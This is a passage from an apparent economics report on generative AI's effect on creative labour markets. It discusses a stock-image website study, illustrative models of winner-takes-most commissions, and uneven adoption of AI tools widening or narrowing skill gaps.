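The effects are much larger in a market that lets AI-generated work compete directly with other work. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a stock-image website that began to accept AI-generated images in December 2022, but only on some subjects. It excluded others, such as those involving brand names. They compared the changes in the two kinds of subject.

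| Monthly outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% |
| Active sellers who don't use AI | −23% |
| New images | +78% |
| Images sold | +39% |

Buyers chose many of the AI-generated images even though the website labelled them. The images on sale also became more varied, unlike the stories in the GPT-4 experiment, probably partly because many new sellers arrived. Sales grew by 39% while the number of active sellers grew by 88%, which suggests that the average active seller sold about a quarter fewer images. This estimate is rough because old images can still sell after people stop uploading.

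The quality of new images, measured by software that predicts how well they will sell, rose by about 2 per cent. It also rose among sellers who stayed on the website and did not use AI, which Goldberg and Lam interpret as a sign that weaker artists were leaving. Such departures could make a skill gap seem to narrow when nobody has improved. If three artists produce work that scores 30, 50 and 70 points and the weakest leaves, the gap between best and worst falls from 40 points to 20.

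Goldberg and Lam did not measure artists' skill directly, so they can't say how much of this happened. Some artists may also have moved from subjects where AI was allowed to subjects where it wasn't. That would make the fall in non-AI work look too large, because the comparison subjects would have gained the artists who left the others. The website charges the same for every image, so the study shows how AI affected sales but not what would happen to prices elsewhere.

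### When the best work gets most of the money

A magazine needs only one cover picture, and an artist whose picture comes a close second usually gets nothing. Small differences in quality can then lead to large differences in income.

Suppose one professional and ten beginners compete for 100 commissions, and each client buys only the best picture. The professional's pictures average 70 points with or without AI, while the beginners' average 40 without it and 60 with it. Everyone's scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

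| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill gap | 30 points | 10 points |
| Commissions won by the professional | 90 | 32 |
| Commissions won by each beginner | 1 | 7 |

AI cuts the skill gap by two thirds, but the professional still earns nearly five times as much as each beginner. The professional's income also falls by almost two thirds, even though their pictures are no worse, because the ten beginners are now stronger competitors. A trial that reported only average ratings would show neither effect.

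If the clients instead bought every picture that scored at least 50, the beginners would gain much more. How a narrower skill gap affects pay therefore depends partly on how many works buyers need. A website that needs thousands of adequate product pictures may pay many people similar amounts, while a prize or a magazine cover goes only to the person whose picture is judged best, even if the margin is small.

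### When some people use AI more than others

Experiments usually give everyone in the AI condition the same assistant for free. Outside experiments, people have to hear about a tool, pay for it, learn to use it and be willing to use it. If skilled people adopt AI more often, it can widen the gap even though it helps less skilled users more.

Suppose skilled writers score 30 points higher than less skilled writers without AI, and using AI adds 10 points to a skilled writer's score and 20 to a less skilled writer's. If everybody uses AI, the gap falls to 20 points. If only 80 per cent of skilled writers and 30 per cent of less skilled writers use it, the skilled group gains 8 points on average and the less skilled group gains 6, so the gap grows to 32.

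At Alibaba, by contrast, the weakest customer-service agents used the AI's suggestions most. Even with equal access, people may not benefit equally. In the German trial, apprentices who rated themselves as better at using AI generally gained more from ChatGPT, while their prior level of schooling made no consistent difference. Brosch and colleagues also cite evidence that people use an AI tool more, and gain more from it, when they are trained to use it. A publisher that wants to help its weaker writers might therefore need to teach them to use an assistant as well as pay for it.
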